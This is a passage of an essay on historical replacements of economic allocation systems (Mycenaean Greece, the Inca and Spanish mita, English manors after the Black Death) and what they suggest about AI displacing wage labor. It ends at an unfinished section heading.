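# How allocation systems have been replaced in the past and what AI-driven labor displacement might require

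## What an allocation system does, and what wages do in ours

An allocation system is the rules and institutions by which a society decides who does what work, what gets produced and who receives it. Bronze Age palaces collected grain and labor and issued rations. English villagers once grazed animals by customary right on land that belonged to others. Soviet ministries set output targets and fixed prices. Most countries today have a market economy, in which prices guide most production and most people live by selling labor or goods. The older systems were all replaced, some over centuries and some within a few years, and the people who lived through the change often suffered greatly.

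In market economies, most households get most of their income by selling their labor. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people now sell, that income could shrink or vanish for many households, and they would need another way to get goods. Past replacements of allocation systems are the main evidence on how such a change might go.

### Directing production and distributing income

The philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, described an economic system as regulating what a society produces and by what means, who receives it and in return for which contributions, and how much goes to saving and public goods. The two main jobs in that description are directing production and distributing the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise uses "economy" for the productive and distributive activities of a country or region, of which markets are only a part.

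In a market, the same prices do both jobs, so people easily mistake the two for one. The price of bread guides how much bakers bake, and bakers live on what is left of that price after their costs.

A pensioner buying a loaf in Vienna shows that the two jobs can be done separately. She pays the market price, and the baker responds to her money as to anyone else's, so her spending still helps direct production. But her money did not come from selling anything that month. In Austria, about 80% of the income of people over 65 comes from public transfers, according to the OECD's *Incomes of older people*. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 56%, with another 27% from work, 10% from capital and 7% from private occupational schemes. Even the 27% probably overstates what older people earn, because the OECD measures income by household and some of the pay belongs to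 younger relatives.

Public pensions free retirees from needing a current wage, but they still depend on wages. Many are based on what a person earned before retiring, and governments finance them largely from taxes and contributions on the wages of people still at work. A system that replaced wages throughout society could not rely on them in these ways.

Rawls made the same distinction for prices. Prices have an allocative function, which is to direct resources to good uses, and a distributive function, which is to set the income people receive for what they contribute. On his account, a socialist government should charge firms interest on capital and rent on land and forests, because they would otherwise use these resources badly, but the money would go to the state rather than to private owners. He made an exception for work of all kinds, because even under socialism the price of labor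 goes to the worker as income.

In *Free to Choose*, the economists Milton Friedman and Rose Friedman (1980) doubted that the separation could go far. They argued that prices transmit information, give people an incentive to act on it, and determine who gets how much, and that a government that stops prices from affecting incomes loses the other two effects as well. Their example was Red Adair, who capped runaway oil wells for a living. If he had received the same income whether or not he did the job, he might have done it once for the excitement, but hardly as a career. Where prices cannot affect incomes, they wrote, "the only alternative is command". They conceded that prices need not determine incomes completely, which leaves room for taxes and transfers.

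The two books nearly agree about labor but disagree about land, buildings and machines. Rawls held that such assets are productive no matter who collects the return. Friedman and Friedman held that nobody looks after what nobody owns, and pointed to Soviet buildings that looked decrepit a year or two after construction. If AI let machines do most of the work, the argument that people need pay in order to work would apply to fewer people, but the argument that someone needs a reason to build and maintain the machines would be no weaker.

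### Polanyi's forms of exchange

Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) supplied the usual vocabulary for the ways goods move through a society. Polanyi wanted to show that for most of history people had organized production and distribution without a market system.

Under reciprocity, goods pass between people with standing obligations to each other. On the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a man gave the finest part of his crop to his sister's family, and his own household received crops from his wife's brother. Coastal villages gave fish to partner villages inland and received breadfruit from them, as gifts made at different times and without written accounts. The system works only where kin groups or villages come in matching pairs or sets, a pattern Polanyi called symmetry.

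Redistribution requires a center that collects goods and labor and sends them out again, by custom, law or decree. In New Kingdom Egypt, according to Polanyi, officials registered what peasants and craftsmen produced and moved what was not consumed locally from smaller storehouses to larger ones, as far as the pharaoh's court. Redistribution in this sense need not be equal. Rations differed sharply by rank, and archaic kingdoms issued their stores mainly to officials, soldiers and a leisure class. "Taxes and transfers" is a clearer term for the modern practice of taxing some people and paying others.

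Householding means that a group, such as a peasant family, a village or a manor, produces for its own use. It can be as despotic as the household of a Roman patriarch or as democratic as the communal farms of the South Slavs. The economic historian Anne Mayhew notes in *Markets to Market to Protection* that Polanyi later reclassified householding as small-scale redistribution.

Market exchange, the remaining form, moves goods between buyers and sellers at prices they bargain over. Markets are thousands of years old, but in a market system land, labor and capital are also for sale, and households obtain goods only with what they earn by selling. Polanyi dated the market system to the nineteenth century and held that every economy before the end of feudalism in Western Europe ran on reciprocity, redistribution, householding "or some combination of the three".

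Historians have since found considerable market activity in Babylonia and Rome, so the claim that markets were incidental before modern times looks too strong, though the classification may still hold. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whose objection Mayhew reports, observed that Maya blade makers got more cutting edge from each unit of obsidian the farther they lived from its source, as people who respond to costs would. Mayhew replies that thrift with a scarce material is rational under any system and does not reveal how the blade makers got their food. Arguments about markets often confuse whether people calculate with how they receive their living, and Mayhew's reply rightly separates the two.

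No society has used only one form. *Redistributive Economies from a Theoretical and Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Nakassis, Parkinson and Galaty, 2011) stresses that Polanyi's categories do not exclude one another, although one usually dominates, and disputes whether the Bronze Age Aegean should be called "redistributive" at all. The kingdom of Ur in Mesopotamia, around 2100 BC, had the most centralized state economy known from the ancient Near East, yet most of the laborers who drew rations there worked for the state only part of the time and must have had other support. A family today also combines the forms when it lives on, for example, a salary, a child benefit, home-cooked meals and a neighbor's help with the roof.

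One system has replaced another when the dominant distribution channel, the route by which most households get most of their living, has changed. The old channel usually survives in a smaller role. The Soviet Union still had a planned economy late in its history, though Friedman and Friedman report that farm workers' private plots took up less than 1% of the agricultural land and supplied, by some accounts, nearly a third of farm output.

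### Four functions of wages

Market economies distribute income mainly through wages. Wages also give people a reason to work, show where work is needed, and give workers some power over the terms of their work.

The most obvious function of wages is to distribute income. Friedman and Friedman estimated that employee compensation made up roughly three-quarters of all income Americans received through markets around 1980, and that about half of the rest went to proprietors, partly as payment for their own work. Pay for work makes up most of this income because for most people the ability to work is by far the most valuable thing they own. Wages reach children and others who earn nothing only because earners share them at home, so distributing income through wages has always depended on householding.

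A wage gives people an incentive to work by making their living depend on turning up and doing the job. It is never their only motive, since they also weigh a job's interest, danger and status. Other societies obtained work by other means. Polanyi describes Trobriand gardeners who displayed their food in public because slack work cost them their reputation, and Egyptian peasants who delivered their taxes in kind because they dreaded punishment. An economy that still needed human work but stopped paying for it would have to choose among incentives like these.

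The wage signal is about where to work, not whether to work. When demand for wood rises, Friedman and Friedman explain, loggers' wages rise, and some people who were indifferent between logging and another trade move into logging, without any official having to know how many loggers the country needs. Soviet planners needed this signal too. They fixed wages, but mostly filled jobs by offering pay and taking applicants. Rawls, who had no objection to socialism as such, found it hard to see how a society without some differences in earnings could avoid directing people to jobs by command. Friedman and Friedman called large-scale allocation of workers by compulsion infeasible, but slavery and serfdom lasted for centuries, which is evidence that compulsion is feasible, though terrible for the people under it.

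Workers have bargaining power because they can withhold labor. A strike at a sawmill stops the supply of planks, which costs the owner money every day, and the owner may find it cheaper to raise pay. Even without a union, a worker who can leave for another job has some of this power. A wage that reflects a strong union is a poor guide to where more workers are needed, and Friedman and Friedman complained that unions that restrict entry to a trade distort the information in wages. But bargaining power gives workers a means of defending their income, which the other functions of wages do not provide. The Viennese pensioner has a vote, and perhaps a claim that a court would enforce, but she has no labor to withhold if her government cuts her pension.

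AI could reduce this power even while it makes a country richer. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), a paper about markets for work that buyers can confirm a human did, says productivity may rise while workers lose status and bargaining power. It predicts that control over AI infrastructure will concentrate that power among the owners of capital.

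Anyone who proposes a replacement for wages has to show how it would perform each of their functions, or why that function would no longer be needed. Households need income under any technology, but the need for incentives and signals depends on how much human work an economy still uses. If AI did half of all tasks, people would still be needed for the remaining jobs, and a scheme that weakened their reasons to take those jobs would do harm. With transformative AI, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically valuable tasks without human help, incentives and signals for human workers would hardly matter, and paying everyone regardless of work would become much easier to defend on economic grounds. But workers would also lose their bargaining power, since nobody can gain anything by withholding labor that nobody needs, so people would be least able to insist on such payments when the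 payments would do the least economic harm.

### How to compare the cases

The same questions apply to each historical replacement.

- What triggered it? Plagues, wars and invasions kill people whatever the economic system, and the new arrangement should not take the blame for deaths that belong to its trigger.
- How fast did it go? The relevant interval runs from the first serious break in the old channel to the time when most households lived by the new one.
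- How many people died, and who lost income, land or legal standing? A change can ruin many people and kill few, so deaths and losses need separate counts.
- Who held the new claims? A claim is a right, in law or custom, to part of what a society produces. Abolishing one set of claims does not settle who gets the next.
- Did the new channel work before the old one failed? If it did not, households had to survive the interval on savings, relatives or charity.

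The answers support only modest conclusions because there are perhaps a dozen usable cases, and they are not independent, since Chinese planners in the 1950s borrowed from Soviet practice. The records are also very unequal. The Aegean palaces left a small body of administrative texts, while twentieth-century states left censuses and food statistics. An estimate of losses in Greece around 1200 BC is therefore not directly comparable to one for China in 1960, even if both are given as percentages.

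Nakassis and colleagues warn that general models blur the differences between particular societies. The label "redistribution", for instance, covers both the dependent women who wove for the Mycenaean palaces in return for subsistence rations and a male weaver who received far more grain than he needed to live. Goods moved in the same pattern in both cases, but the weavers' lives probably had little in common.

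The most serious gap in the historical evidence is that no earlier case shows what happens to people's claims when those in power can do without their labor. Particular skills have lost value, but human labor as a whole never has. Hunting and trapping paid well in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century America and much less in the twentieth, but a trapper's children could find other work. Lords, planters, factory owners and planners all needed people to work for them, and much of the conflict over allocation systems was about who would control that work. The nearest evidence comes from states that live on oil or mineral income, but it is only partial because these states still need many workers.

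## Two redistributive states and how they ended: Mycenaean Greece and the Inca Empire

Mycenaean Greece and the Inca Empire are standard examples of redistribution in Polanyi's sense, in which goods and labor flow to a center and out again. Both ended abruptly. The Greek palaces fell around 1200 BC, for reasons archaeologists still dispute, and nothing similar took their place. The Spanish began conquering the Inca Empire in 1532 and kept the part of its system most useful to them, the government's right to demand labor.

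### How the palace at Pylos worked

Pylos was the capital of a state that covered about 2,000 square kilometers of Messenia, in southwestern Greece. Its clerks kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek, which was deciphered in 1952. Excavators have found about 1,000 tablets there, written by just over thirty people, and most date from the palace's last year. The classicist Thomas Palaima describes what scholars have learned from them in a chapter of Hudson and Wunsch's *Creating Economic Order* (2004).

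The cycle began with deliveries to the palace, which divided its territory into sixteen districts and set what each one owed. One tablet lists the recycled bronze that officials expected from every district. The palace also needed labor, and its clerks kept lists of rowers, soldiers, herdsmen and wall-builders. It relied on village land collectives, each called a *damos*, to grow its grain. In *Redistribution in Aegean Palatial Societies*, the archaeologist Paul Halstead (2011) suggests that these collectives may have worked the fields for a share of the crop.

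The clerks then noted who had delivered and who had not. Their notes were short reminders without prices. Michael Ventris, who deciphered the script, observed that the clerks never equated a quantity of one good with a quantity of another. A district owed bronze because of its standing obligation to the palace, and nobody had to work out how much cloth the bronze was worth. Archaeologists have found no written contracts or title deeds, and no tablets in private houses.

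Just over 1,000 people lived on rations from the palace's stores. They included groups of women who made cloth, whom Palaima describes as totally dependent, in effect slaves. Other people held plots of land, often in return for service, and the palace monitored these plots.

Palace workers turned wool, flax and olive oil into fine textiles and perfumed oil. The palace traded some of these products abroad for copper and tin, the ingredients of bronze, and gave others to its supporters. It also held large feasts to bring local notables together under its authority. Palace textile production could be large. According to the archaeologist Sarah Murray's *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece* (2017), the palace at Knossos, on Crete, claimed the wool of about 100,000 sheep, and its records mention 500 women working in cloth production, perhaps half the real number.

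Still, the palace at Pylos dealt directly with only part of its kingdom's population. Its clerks recorded some 4,000 to 5,000 individuals, many of them only as anonymous members of a work group, in a population that archaeologists put at 50,000 to 100,000. The records therefore covered between 4% and 10% of the people, and the ration list covered 1% or 2%. The tablets name about 240 places, of which archaeologists have found only about 150. Most villagers dealt with clan heads and local chiefs and felt the palace's influence only occasionally. Pylos had also controlled its full territory for little more than a century when it fell.

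### The dispute over "redistribution"

These figures help explain why Nakassis and colleagues reject the label "redistributive" for the Aegean palaces. They trace the label to two older theories, neither of which has held up well.

In 1931 the Assyriologist Anton Deimel described Mesopotamian cities in which the temple owned all the land and the entire population worked for rations. Polanyi drew on this picture, as did the historian Moses Finley in his account of the Greek palaces. Later research has not supported it even for the best candidate, the kingdom of Ur under its third dynasty ("Ur III"). The historian Johannes Renger does argue that Ur's system of rations and service included most of the population. But besides the part-time laborers already mentioned, some households lived outside the system, and some land was in private or communal hands, though scholars disagree about how much.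 The state also drew its income mainly from labor on its own large estates rather than from collecting and redistributing what villages produced.

The other theory, from anthropology, held that early chiefs gained power by pooling the products of specialized villages, so that fishing villages got grain and farming villages got fish. In the late 1970s the anthropologist Timothy Earle showed that Hawaii, a leading example, did not fit the theory. Each Hawaiian community grew a full range of food for itself, and the chiefs spent what they collected on public feasts and their own followers. Earle called this mobilization, in which a center collects goods mainly to support the elite and its workers. Linear B scholars found the same pattern in Greece, and the archaeologist John Cherry summed it up as "what goes up, stays up".

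Halstead agrees that most economic activity probably took place outside the system the clerks recorded, but he would keep the word "redistribution" for exchanges of goods and services between the palace and its subjects, which followed rank and obligation rather than equal value. The disagreement is largely about vocabulary. On either view, the palace distributed goods to its own dependents and a narrow elite, while the great majority of households lived on what they grew.

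It is less clear whether the palaces also protected farmers against bad harvests. Some archaeologists think relief in drought years was one of the main ways palaces made small farmers depend on them. The archaeologist Kostis Christakis, whose work Halstead reviews, judges that palace stores were too small to help the wider population. Halstead doubts that the surviving storage jars can settle the question for Crete, because people can store grain in ways that leave little trace.

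### The collapse around 1200 BC

The palace at Pylos was destroyed between about 1200 and 1180 BC, and other palaces in southern Greece fell in the same period, perhaps over several decades. Writing disappeared with them. Smaller settlements were also destroyed early in the twelfth century, including Lefkandi and Kynos on the Euboean Gulf and Koukounaries on the island of Paros. The rulers of Pylos seem to have expected trouble, because they had recently enlarged the palace's storage and restricted access to the building.

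Scholars have blamed the Mycenaean collapse on earthquakes, drought, famine, internal revolt, a breakdown of trade and attacks by the "Sea Peoples", raiders known mainly from Egyptian and Syrian texts. Several of these may have combined, and some could just as easily be results of the collapse as causes.

*Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues, 2013) concludes that drought caused famine, which drove the Sea Peoples to move and to attack cities that were already short of food. The study compared pollen from a sediment core in a salt lake on Cyprus with a similar record from the Syrian coast. Both records indicate dry conditions from about 1200 to 850 BC, and farming around the Cypriot site declined sharply at the start of that period.

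The timing is different near Pylos. Finné, Holmgren and colleagues (2017), in *Late Bronze Age climate change and the destruction of the Mycenaean Palace*, analyzed a stalagmite from a cave on an island just off the coast. Stalagmites grow in layers, and in this region the layers from wetter years contain less heavy oxygen, which makes them a rough record of rainfall. The team dated the stalagmite at 24 points and measured its oxygen about every five years through the critical period. They found a dry phase of about twenty years around 1250 BC, some two to eight decades before the palace fell. Conditions were generally wet, though unsteady, when the palace was destroyed. A long drying trend began around 1200 BC and became pronounced after about 1150 BC.

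This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drought brought down Pylos directly, although the dates are uncertain by about thirty years either way. The palace had survived the earlier dry phase, but that phase may have weakened it. Finné and colleagues think the later drying matters more for explaining why nobody rebuilt the palace. With less rain, farmers would have had smaller surpluses for a would-be ruler to tax.

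A loss of trade is a weaker explanation for the collapse. Imported objects become rarer in Greece after 1200 BC, and many archaeologists have inferred that the loss of foreign luxuries undermined the elite. Murray counted 209 known imports from the last palace period and 111 from the period that followed. She estimates that the population also fell by about half, so imports per person hardly changed. She concludes that the trade routes stayed open but there were fewer Greeks to buy foreign goods.

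### How many people Greece lost

Murray estimates that the core areas of Greece had about 600,000 people in the late Bronze Age and about 330,000 around 1000 BC. No census exists for either date, and she used a different method for each estimate.

For the Bronze Age, she assumed about fifteen palace centers averaging 60 hectares, with 200 people per hectare, which gives 180,000 townspeople. She then added 2.5 country dwellers for each townsperson, for a total of 630,000, and rounded it down.

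For 1000 BC, Murray worked backward from the fourth century BC, when written sources suggest Greece had about two million people. The historian Walter Scheidel had argued that the population probably grew by 0.25% to 0.45% a year in the intervening centuries. At 0.3%, the population six centuries earlier would have been about 330,000. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, ranging from 440,000 at 0.25% to 130,000 at 0.45%. Murray treats her figures as the middle of wide ranges and puts the population decline at 40% to 60%. The number of known settlements fell more steeply, from 296 to 134 to 90 over three successive periods, but archaeologists can easily miss small or short-lived settlements.

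In *Early Iron Age Economies*, the archaeologist Irene Lemos argues that this kind of calculation, which projects backward from a much later period, ignores centuries of fluctuation and large differences between regions. Surveys often miss this period's remains, many of its sites lie under later towns, and excavators have rarely uncovered a whole settlement or cemetery. Unlike scholars who hold that people merely scattered into smaller places, Lemos thinks it would be wrong to deny a decline, but equally unwise to be confident about its size.

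Even an accurate population estimate would not show how many people died. If the population shrank evenly from 600,000 to 330,000 over two centuries, it fell by about 0.3% a year, which a slightly lower birth rate and some emigration could explain. But Murray's figures are also compatible with a sudden loss of around 75% right after the palaces fell, which would have been one of the worst disasters in European history, followed by two centuries of growth. There is not yet enough evidence to distinguish these possibilities, or to separate deaths caused by the loss of the palace system from deaths caused by the wars, droughts or epidemics that may have destroyed it.

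### Living without the palaces

Lemos finds no attempt anywhere in Greece to restore palace administration after 1200 BC. People organized production through households, which stored their own grain, oil and wine, kept a mix of animals and grew several crops. Excavators find loom weights in every house of the period, and pottery kilns and metalworking areas in or near house compounds. Some households went beyond bare subsistence and made goods for exchange, and a few were wealthy enough to provide very fine cloth for their dead.

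Specialized work did shrink. Linear B clerks had words for many trades, but only about forty of these words survived into the Homeric poems several centuries later, including those for potter and bronze smith. The words for shipbuilder, wheelwright and perfume maker disappeared. As Murray notes, a lost word does not always mean a lost trade, but there is no evidence that anyone still made luxury goods on the palaces' scale.

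Recovery was fastest where the palaces had controlled least. Settlements along the Euboean Gulf and inland in central Greece were soon thriving, and the number of burials in the northwest suggests that the population there grew. Messenia, which Pylos had governed closely, lost much of its population. Tiryns, a former palace center, was the exception. It attracted newcomers and grew after 1200 BC. Villages that had kept control of their own farming may have had less to rebuild, which would explain the general pattern. But Messenia may also have suffered more violence or drier weather, so weak palace control was not necessarily the reason for the difference.

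Most Greek households came through without a new distribution channel because they could still live on their own farming, which had never depended on the palace. A household that lives on wages today has no such reserve, so the Greek case is a poor guide to what would happen if wages failed. The closest equivalent to modern wage earners were the thousand or so people on the ration lists at Pylos, and nobody knows what became of them.

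It is nearly as hard to say who gained, though local leaders are the most likely to have done so. In the tablets, a *basileus* is a village notable who might, for instance, be in charge of a group of smiths. The word later came to mean "king" in Greek. At Vronda, on Crete, the largest building had ample storerooms that local leaders probably controlled. At Nichoria, in Messenia, the inhabitants left their houses after Pylos fell, and a single large household later dominated the site.

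Ordinary farmers no longer had to make deliveries to a palace and may have kept more of their harvest, but a local chief could have demanded a share instead, and no surviving records would show it. People buried in the twelfth century at Achaia Clauss, in the northwest, were generally in good health. But skeletons are limited evidence, because many communities cremated their dead or left children and the old out of their cemeteries, and researchers cannot tell from bones whether someone was a former palace dependent or a free farmer. The women who wove for rations may have gained their freedom, found new masters or starved.

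### Labor service under the Incas

The Inca Empire, which lasted from about 1400 to 1532, had no writing, but its officials kept numbers on knotted cords called *khipu*. One record, which a Spanish inspector reported in 1567, covered some 20,000 households, or about 100,000 people, in a single kingdom beside Lake Titicaca. The Incas counted everyone who might owe work, whereas Pylos recorded the people its palace had a particular use for. Nearly every Inca household owed work, because each married man, except the leaders of large communities, owed the state several months of labor a year, mostly farming near his home.

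*Reciprocity and Redistribution in Andean Civilizations* (Murra 2020), a set of lectures the anthropologist John Murra gave in 1969, describes how the Inca state took labor from households but let them keep their own fields and harvests. In return, the state gave feasts with large quantities of maize beer, as a neighbor feeds people who come to help with the harvest. State workers filled storehouses with food and cloth, which supplied the army, officials and people on labor duty.

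Murra thought the Inca system could do without markets because Andean communities produced varied goods themselves. Potatoes, maize, coca and llama pasture each need a different altitude, so a community sent some of its families to live permanently in other zones, several days' walk away. These colonists exchanged products with the home settlement and kept their rights to land there, so kin groups did much of what traders do elsewhere.

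Murra also saw that the Incas had turned a mutual obligation into a tax, though the feasts preserved its original form. Neighbors who help each other can refuse or ask for help in return, but a peasant could not ask the emperor to work in his field, and the emperor decided how much work a feast was worth. Murra argued that the state generally did not need violence to enforce the tax and made no large-scale use of slaves.

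More recent research qualifies the picture of a single economy without markets. According to Covey and Dalton (2025), in *Economies of the Inca World*, scholars at first relied on Spanish colonial documents, which emphasize royal monopolies and labor tribute, and anthropologists later emphasized local self-sufficiency and reciprocity. Archaeological work in the capital region and the provinces indicates much more variety. Inca rulers did little to encourage trade between regions, but specialized traders worked on the edges of the empire, and some of this trade continued under Inca rule. Murra's account probably fits the steep central highlands better than the empire as a whole.

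### From labor service to tribute and forced mining

The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire coincided with epidemics that killed a large part of the population. These deaths were mainly part of what ended the Inca system, not a result of the system that replaced it, but they made labor scarce, which shaped what followed.

At first the Spanish Crown rewarded conquerors with an *encomienda*, the right to take labor from the people of a particular area. It soon feared these men as a rival power and replaced them over time with salaried officials. Labor tribute gradually turned into a head tax. Both the *encomienda* and the later labor draft depended on Andean chiefs, who had raised workers for the Incas and now raised them for the Spanish.

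The draft for the mines, called the *mita* after the Inca labor service, began in 1573. Melissa Dell explains the reasons for it in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Miners had discovered silver at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, in 1545, and free workers had produced large amounts of it in the 1550s. Then epidemics reduced the number of workers, and wages rose. The government drafted workers to regain the earlier output without paying the higher wages.

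More than 200 communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to Potosí or to the mercury mines at Huancavelica, which supplied mercury for refining silver. The quota was 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. A man was supposed to serve once every seven years. He might walk to mines above 4,000 meters from as far as 1,000 kilometers away, with some pay for the journey. Community leaders who could not fill their quota had to pay silver to hire replacements.

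The Spanish kept the Inca name, mita, for a very different institution. The Incas had required service from almost everyone, and most people could do it near home. The Spanish drafted workers from one region for distant mines. These workers still owed labor, but the Inca state and what it had given in return were gone.

Scholars disagree about how well the draft was enforced. The economic historians Leticia Abad and Noel Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, describe a system that decayed from within. Some communities paid silver instead of sending men, and some reported suspiciously many newborn girls, since women were exempt. Migrants owed no service in their new homes, so many people moved. Spanish settlers who wanted workers also drew people away by offering wages. The number of men who reported to Potosí fell far below the official quota, and the *mita*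 was nearly unenforced by the time the government abolished it in 1812. Dell accepts that some communities paid to avoid the draft, especially near Potosí, but finds that those in her study area mostly sent men. A 1689 parish census supports her, since the ratio of men to women was 22% lower in *mita* districts than in neighboring ones.

### Dell's study of the *mita*

Dell asked whether the draft still affects living standards today. Simply comparing drafted with exempt districts would not answer this, because the government chose high districts close to the mines, and such places might be poor for other reasons. She therefore studied a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where land and people were alike on both sides. Altitude and ethnic makeup were statistically indistinguishable there, and so were local tax rates and demography just before 1573. Her method, known as regression discontinuity,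 looks for a sudden jump in living standards at the line. The basic equation is

outcome = α + γ · mita + controls + f(location) + boundary segment + error

Here *mita* equals 1 in a drafted district and 0 elsewhere. The term f(location) accounts for gradual change with longitude and latitude, so γ measures only the jump at the boundary. The controls include altitude, slope and, for the consumption data, household size.

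Dell estimated from a 2001 household survey that consumption was about 25% lower on the drafted side. She subtracted transfers to measure what households could produce for themselves. Stunting, meaning a height far below the normal range for a child's age, was about six percentage points more common there in a height census of schoolchildren aged six to nine. The household survey was small, which limited how flexibly she could model location, but the height data covered about four times as many districts.

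Dell's explanation centers on land tenure. Haciendas, large estates with an attached workforce, developed mainly outside the drafted area. Dell attributes this to the colonial government, which restricted estates in *mita* districts and favored communal landholding because it did not want landlords competing for men it needed in the mines. After the draft ended, Peru abolished communal tenure without giving peasants enforceable land titles. Confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed. Estate owners outside the old *mita* area had secure property and political connections, which they used to get roads built. *Mita* districts had less schooling in the past and have fewer roads today, and more of their people are subsistence farmers. *The deep roots of inequality*, an MIT News article, reports a complaint Dell heard in interviews that other farmers grew the same corn but could take it to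 market.

Dell argues that peasants in colonial Peru did not have the option of becoming secure small farmers, and that under those conditions a landlord could shield them from a government that took even more. She does not argue that the estates were good for the people who worked on them. Her argument runs against a well-known theory that unequal landownership is the main cause of Latin America's slow growth. It also suggests that a claim to land is worth little unless a court or a government will uphold it.

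Abad and Maurer dispute both Dell's result and her explanation for it. They used data on 500 of the 585 indigenous settlements that Spanish inspectors had recorded in the 1570s. Population fell more in communities under forced labor during the first century but then recovered, and they found no lasting effect on landownership, literacy, roads or night-time lighting, a common stand-in for economic activity. They also found no clear boundary between drafted and exempt communities. Colonial provinces were groups of people more than fixed territories, so the two kinds of community were intermingled, and Dell would have misclassified some of them by treating whole provinces as drafted or exempt. They add that no historian she cites claims that the government discouraged estates to protect its supply of miners, and that her sources on unrest cover only the drafted side. Dell reviewed an earlier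 version of their paper and criticized its historical data.

The two studies conflict only in part, because Abad and Maurer's outcomes do not include household consumption or children's height, the measures behind Dell's main results. Random errors in classifying districts would normally make a real difference look smaller, so they could not by themselves produce a gap of 25%. Errors that follow provincial lines could, if the provinces differed in other ways. Neighboring places also tend to resemble each other, and Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that research linking modern outcomes to the distant past may therefore greatly overstate its statistical certainty. The evidence that forced labor reduced the population of drafted communities in its first century is fairly strong, but the estimate of a 25% gap in consumption today is contested.

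## From customary rights to wage labor in England, 1348 to 1834

English villagers moved from customary rights to wages over almost five centuries, and for most of that time they relied on both. The Black Death weakened the customary system by making labor scarce, and acts of Parliament later ended most of the common rights that remained. By the 1831 census, laborers' families in British farming outnumbered farmers' families by about five to two.

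### Life on a manor

In the 1340s most English people lived on manors. The lord of a manor kept part of the land, the demesne, for his own crops, and peasant families farmed the rest for themselves. Many were villeins, or serfs, who held land by the custom of the manor and paid for it partly by working on the demesne. A villein also owed fees that the lord could vary, such as the fine for taking over a holding, and needed the lord's permission to leave. Robert Brenner's 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* cites an estimate that lords took about half of what unfree peasants produced. Free tenants generally owed only a fixed rent.

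Villagers also drew part of their living from land that nobody farmed privately. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the rights that survived into the eighteenth century. Villagers could graze animals on common pasture and on the main fields after harvest, cut gorse and bracken, and dig turf for fuel. In *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), Jane Humphries calculated that the milk from one cow could be worth nearly half of a laborer's yearly wage. A family with a cow and free fuel could get through a winter with little paid work. But custom often reserved these rights for the holders of particular cottages or plots, so some of the poorest villagers never had them.

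Wages already existed alongside these claims. About a third of productive labor was hired when the plague arrived, according to Bailey's *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (2025).

### The Black Death and the wage laws

The Black Death killed around half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, and the plague returned several times. Bailey puts the population at about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s and 2.5 million in the mid-1370s. Before the plague, many people had competed for too little work at low pay. Because land and buildings survived, lords and farmers now competed for workers and tenants.

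The royal government tried to stop wages from rising by issuing the Ordinance of Labourers in June 1349, during the plague, and Parliament reinforced it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. The laws fixed pay at pre-plague rates, favored yearly contracts over daily hiring, compelled unemployed people to work, and barred workers from leaving home for the summer if there was work nearby. Fordham University's *Statute of Laborers, 1351* reproduces the text, which limited a master carpenter to 3 pence a day and a reaper to 2 pence in the first week of August. Workers had to swear twice a year to obey, and anyone who refused faced three days or more in the stocks, or jail. The drafters blamed the labor shortage on the "malice of servants" rather than on plague deaths.

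The laws worked for a few years, mainly because the government let communities put the fines toward their taxes. Once it withdrew that incentive in the late 1350s, enforcement weakened. By the early 1370s wage rates were more than 50 percent higher than in the early 1340s, and a carpenter earned 4.3 pence a day.

Bailey searched local court records to test whether the statute had united employers of every rank against workers, as historians had often assumed. He counted the courts that did nothing as well as those that prosecuted. He chose eight manors whose lords had the most reason to use the statute, and on seven of them he found no public prosecutions under it. The court at Colchester, a town that depended on hired labor, dealt with five cases in twelve years of records. Enforcement relied on unpaid jurors and constables, many of whom needed to hire workers themselves. A farmer with grain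 to harvest had good reason to pay above the legal rate and keep quiet about it.

Workers' gains were large but hard to measure. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, find that wages and income per person rose after the plague but stayed high only in some parts of Europe. In an earlier version, they report that English real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose until the mid-fifteenth century. People also seem to have worked fewer days. One estimate is that English peasants worked about 264 days a year in the late thirteenth century and 200 to 210 after the plague. Optimists see this as leisure that workers could finally afford, but the historian John Hatcher argues that laborers could not find steady work, in which case daily wage rates overstate their incomes. Wealth also became more equal in Florence and Savoy, where the richest tenth's share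 fell from 65–70% in the early fourteenth century to about 50% in 1450, but these figures do not cover England.

### The revolt of 1381

Lords kept trying to collect the old dues from peasants whose bargaining position had improved, and the Crown added a poll tax. In June 1381, people from Essex and Kent marched on London. According to Cartwright's *Peasants' Revolt* (2020), their leaders wanted to end the poll tax, the cap on wages and serfdom. The rebels killed lawyers, government ministers and 140 Flemish merchants, according to London Museum's *How the Peasants' Revolt rocked medieval London*.

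The fourteen-year-old king, Richard II, met the rebels at Mile End on June 14 and agreed to abolish serfdom. Officials sent out charters confirming this, and most of the Essex rebels went home, according to History Hit's *What Was the Peasants' Revolt?*. The next day, at a second meeting, the king's men killed the rebel leader Wat Tyler. Parliament then declared the charters void. Its members said they had never freely agreed to them, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Peasants Revolt*.

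Serfdom ended anyway, though the rebels won no formal concessions and no statute abolished it. Brenner judges that the lords' effort to tighten control had failed by 1400. Peasants continued to leave, resist and bargain through the fifteenth century. A lord could not easily hold a villein whom a neighboring lord was eager to take in, so lords who wanted tenants had to accept money rents and drop their other demands.

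### Why scarce labor did not free everyone

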